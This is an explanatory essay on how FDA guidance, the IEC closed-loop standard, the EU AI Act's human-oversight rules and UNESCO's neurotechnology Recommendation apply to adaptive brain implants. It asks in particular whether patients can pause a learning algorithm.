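The noise filter qualifies for the quicker procedure only if the change does not alter the device's basic principles of operation and is supported by credible information, such as data from the trial. The sponsor initially decides whether the change meets these conditions, although it has an interest in avoiding delay.

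These rules are poorly suited to learning algorithms. For the five-day notice, a device change occurs on the day the sponsor distributes the altered device to the investigator, but an algorithm that changes its own rule after implantation involves no such distribution. The most natural reading is that learning within limits described in the approved plan is part of the plan and needs no further notice. On that reading, the FDA and the ethics board have to judge the algorithm's whole range of possible behaviour before the trial, much as the participant does when consenting.

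### The FDA's advice on closed loops

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that automatically adjust a treatment based on measurements from the body, such as insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. The FDA wrote it for companies applying to sell a device, but says many of the recommendations "can also be useful" for experiments. Parts of the guidance apply to implanted neurostimulators, though the FDA warns that their long-term use may raise issues the guidance does not cover. The guidance is not binding, and companies may satisfy the law in other ways.

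The FDA suggests limiting how much treatment a device can deliver at once, how much it can deliver over time, and how fast delivery can change. Examples, in the same order, are Percept's limits on electrical current, the San Francisco implant's cap on daily bursts, and Percept's ramp times.

A device should also detect unsafe conditions and switch to a fallback mode that does not prevent the user from safely taking over the therapy. If the fallback requires user action, the manufacturer should consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. If a patient needs 40 seconds to connect a handset, for example, the safety analysis should include that time. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug pump that loses its sensor continues at a preset rate and notifies the user of the reason for the switch. Pausing adaptation on a Percept has a similar result, except that the patient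 starts it.

The FDA recommends warning users when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without achieving its goal. It also notes that a closed loop can hide a decline in the patient's health, so it wants the user to see past and present delivery. For example, an implant might keep beta power steady for weeks only by delivering more and more current, and a display of beta power alone would not show the increase.

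Human-factors testing examines whether people can use a device safely in realistic conditions. The FDA is concerned about complacency, automation bias (believing the machine without checking), losing track of what the device is doing, and fading skills. It suggests letting trainees experience some of these problems, along with failures of the automation, during practice. Many safeguards for participants rely on the user to notice a developing danger and intervene. If a device's instructions rely on this, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that it is an adequate safeguard.

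The guidance contains little about algorithms that learn. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training and how well the training data represent the intended patients. It invites them to discuss their design with the agency for specific advice on machine learning.

### The IEC standard

For many technical details, the FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers in medical equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the standard, and the FDA cites the July 2020 edition. The FDA recommends following it or an equivalent method but does not require it. The agency relies on the standard for fallback modes, alarms, logs, usability, the analysis of disturbances such as sensor noise, and measures of how a controller responds.

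For example, suppose a controller tries to reduce a patient's beta power from 200 units to 120. Power drops to 104 and then settles at 124. The overshoot is 16 units, a fifth of the intended change, and the steady-state deviation is 4 units. A third measure is the time power took to settle. These measures would show whether the loop is stable and accurate, but a controller could do well on all of them even if the patient would reject its target.

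The FDA adopts the standard's definition of fallback mode, which a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. A mood implant could make someone euphoric while its sensor, software and electrodes all work as designed, leaving no fault to detect. A team that follows the standard on fallback modes therefore still has to decide whether the participant can start the fallback.

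### Planned changes to an algorithm

For products on the market, the FDA can approve some future changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises a manufacturer to describe the changes it plans, how it will develop, test and install them, and what their effects may be. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

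The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the plan should specify whether updates are automatic or manual, how often they may occur, and whether every device gets the same update. A change that is not in the plan, or that fails the plan's tests, needs a new submission. The guidance is nonbinding but has a basis in statute.

A company might plan to refit a pain detector's weights every month. It could install a new version only if it recognised at least 90 percent of severe pain episodes in stored recordings and left the current limits unchanged. Making the device treat low mood as well would fall outside the plan.

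A predetermined change control plan resembles a participant's consent to a range of behaviour, but the agreement is between the manufacturer and the FDA. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, writes that labels should tell users that the device has such a plan and that its performance may change. Such a label would warn patients about updates but would not give them the power to refuse one. The guidance applies only to marketing applications, so an experimental algorithm remains under the investigational rules.

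### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will legally require human oversight of many AI-enabled medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, a high-risk system must let its overseers understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse what it does. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

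A button that only cuts an implant's current could fail the safe-state requirement, while one that switches the implant to a tested fixed setting should meet it. Under Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, a system should also, where appropriate, have built-in constraints it cannot override. An upper limit on current is one such constraint.

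The EU AI Act applies on top of medical-device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* that a device's AI is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside "notified body" and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. Most AI-enabled devices need such an assessment. During negotiations over the amendments, industry associations asked for medical devices to be regulated only under device law, but EU lawmakers refused. The European Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones.

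The duty in Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, was in force when Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) appeared on 29 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* puts the new start date for AI embedded in regulated products at 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, have until 2 December 2027. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would regulate medical devices mainly under device law, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. If it passes, Article 14 may never fully apply to brain implants.

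Some implants may fall outside the EU AI Act even after 2028. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. A controller trained on patients' recordings clearly does this, but the Percept stimulator compares a signal with thresholds set by a clinician, which arguably involves no such inference. The Act could therefore require a stop button for the trained controller, while only medical device law would apply to Percept. The stricter duty would then fall on the device whose behaviour is harder to predict, although patients can need to stop either one.

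### Research exemptions

Many experiments will not have to follow Article 14. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's guide, does not apply to AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The Tübingen experiment, in which an algorithm chose when to stimulate volunteers' brains, seems to fit the first exemption if its software served only research. A company testing a future product in patients' homes would find it harder to claim either exemption, because its purpose is commercial and the testing takes place outside a laboratory. Many trials fall between these cases. For example, a university might develop an algorithm purely for research and later license it to the company that made the implant. Baker McKenzie's *The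 EU AI Act and medicines R&D* (2024) calls the legal position "far murkier" for medical devices than for medicines.

According to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempt researchers must still follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law. A clinical trial of an implant therefore requires ethical review and informed consent. But the duty to provide a stop that leaves the system in a safe state may not apply to the experiments in which an algorithm has the most freedom to learn, so an ethics board has to ask for one.

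### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It is not legally binding, but it could become a starting point for binding legislation, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. In the blog's summary, people should have the right to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology or have others use it on them. Consent must be free and informed.

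A January 2026 brochure by the Canadian, German and UK national commissions for UNESCO lists some of the provisions adopted in the Recommendation. It prohibits open or implicit pressure to use neurotechnology, especially on vulnerable groups such as people with mental health conditions. Employees should opt in individually and be able to opt out at any time. Consumer devices should have simple opt-out features.

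The brochure mentions closed loops only under consumer products. Paragraph 140 covers "closed-loop environments" alongside recommender systems, nudging and marketing during sleep. Paragraphs 132 and 138 concern harm and manipulation, particularly by devices that exploit the brain's dopamine reward system. That is relevant to the patient who asked to feel happier than his doctor would allow, but he had a medical implant, and the brochure's medical examples concern research funding, fair access and consent to the use of neural data. On AI, Inside Privacy reports that states should ban the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes and restrict its use for nudging.

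The May 2025 draft described autonomy in more detail. According to the passage quoted by The Sociable, autonomy is relational as well as individual because it arises from a person's dealings with others, and people should be able to make free decisions throughout a technology's life cycle. The first idea would support letting a participant name somebody to watch over them, and the second would support asking for consent more than once. Both ideas come from a draft, so they cannot establish what the member states finally agreed.

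### From devices to infrastructure

In September 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on AI combined with neurotechnology. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* sets out the group's argument that protecting individuals' brain data is too narrow an aim. The group wants governments to look at the whole infrastructure that companies and researchers use to collect brain data and influence people with it: the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services, business practices and institutions.

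Looking beyond individual controls is useful for closed-loop interfaces. A participant might have a working pause button and full access to their recordings, yet depend on a company's server for each new version of the algorithm. If the company closed the server or changed the algorithm's goal for all users, the pause button would give the participant no say in that decision. But a broader focus can also make individual needs easier to overlook. Participants still need a control they can use immediately if stimulation feels wrong, however governments regulate cloud services.

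The group argues that such systems differ from ordinary digital ones because they may infer hidden mental states, adapt to a person and shape that person's thinking through continuous feedback. It acknowledges that many of these capabilities remain unevenly developed, and wants rules proportionate to both present and plausible future abilities.

Fears of manipulation often go beyond what current devices can do. *Mind over machine*, Lennon's article for UN News, quotes the UNESCO official Dafna Feinholz, who warned that neurotechnologies could change people's nervous systems and so allow others to manipulate them. Nothing in the published trials of adaptive implants resembles this. Approved devices follow fixed rules, and clinicians struggle to keep the devices' thresholds suited to a patient's symptoms, a much simpler task than steering opinions.

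Some legal scholars doubt the case for creating new human rights for the brain, or "neurorights". *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* observes that the debate over them seems to be ending, and that several official reports have found no evident need for them. Exaggerated fears can also do harm by frightening patients away from a treatment that works and by drawing lawmakers' attention to mind control when a badly set threshold is a more common problem.

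The sceptics are right about deliberate manipulation by present devices, but ordinary stimulators without any AI have accidentally changed patients' judgement, causing mania and compulsive use. Rules against manipulation would do little for those patients because nobody intended the effect.

### Who holds the stop button

The texts differ in whom they give power to.

| Text | Binding? | Applies to experiments? | Who oversees or decides |
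|---|---|---|---|
| US investigational device rules | Yes | Yes | Sponsor, FDA and ethics board |
| FDA closed-loop guidance | No | It may be useful | The "user", who may be a clinician, patient or carer |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | No, when used through the FDA's guidance | It may be useful | The user, as the FDA applies it |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | No | No | Manufacturer and FDA |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From August 2028 for medical devices | Often exempt | Whoever is assigned oversight |
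| UNESCO Recommendation | No | Yes | The individual, on whether to use the technology |

Research participants have a binding right to leave a study, but none of these texts clearly guarantees them the much more precise control of pausing the algorithm while keeping the treatment.

The AI Act requires a system's deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements* explains. The definition of a deployer reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight* excludes people using AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so the deployer of an implant would usually be the hospital, not the patient. The hospital could make the patient one of the overseers, but a device whose only stop button was on the clinician's programmer might still comply.

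There are good reasons to give the job to a professional. A neurologist can recognise a misread signal and knows which patients could become dangerously ill without stimulation. Professionals also have legal duties and can lose their licence for neglecting them. Many of the FDA's examples come from anaesthesia and intensive care, where the patient may be unconscious and somebody else has to take over. In a mood trial, the clinician also has the advantage that the device is not acting on their own brain.

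The clinician is rarely with the patient, who can feel at home that something is wrong hours before anyone checks a log. Clinicians may also define success differently from patients, and those running a trial have an interest in keeping the algorithm on. Their expertise is a strong reason to let them set the limits and choose the fallback, but it does little to justify preventing patients from switching to a fallback that the clinician has already tested.

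The gap may exist partly because patients did not help write these rules. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies* (Robertson, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 sets of ethical guidelines and frameworks found in a June 2023 search. Seventeen discussed agency and autonomy, but none reported involving people with lived experience. Some of the groups that wrote them may have consulted patients without reporting it, and trial participants have since published their own recommendations in *OUR BCI*.

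Regulators could do more to protect participants with their existing guidance. If a manufacturer's safety case relies on patients noticing a problem and pressing pause, the FDA wants evidence that they can. For a mood implant, human-factors tests on healthy volunteers with a dummy handset would not provide that evidence. The manufacturer would have to test patients at the highest permitted stimulation, after weeks of use, to see whether they still recognise the warning signs and act on them. If they do not, the device needs a lower stimulation limit or someone else who can pause it.
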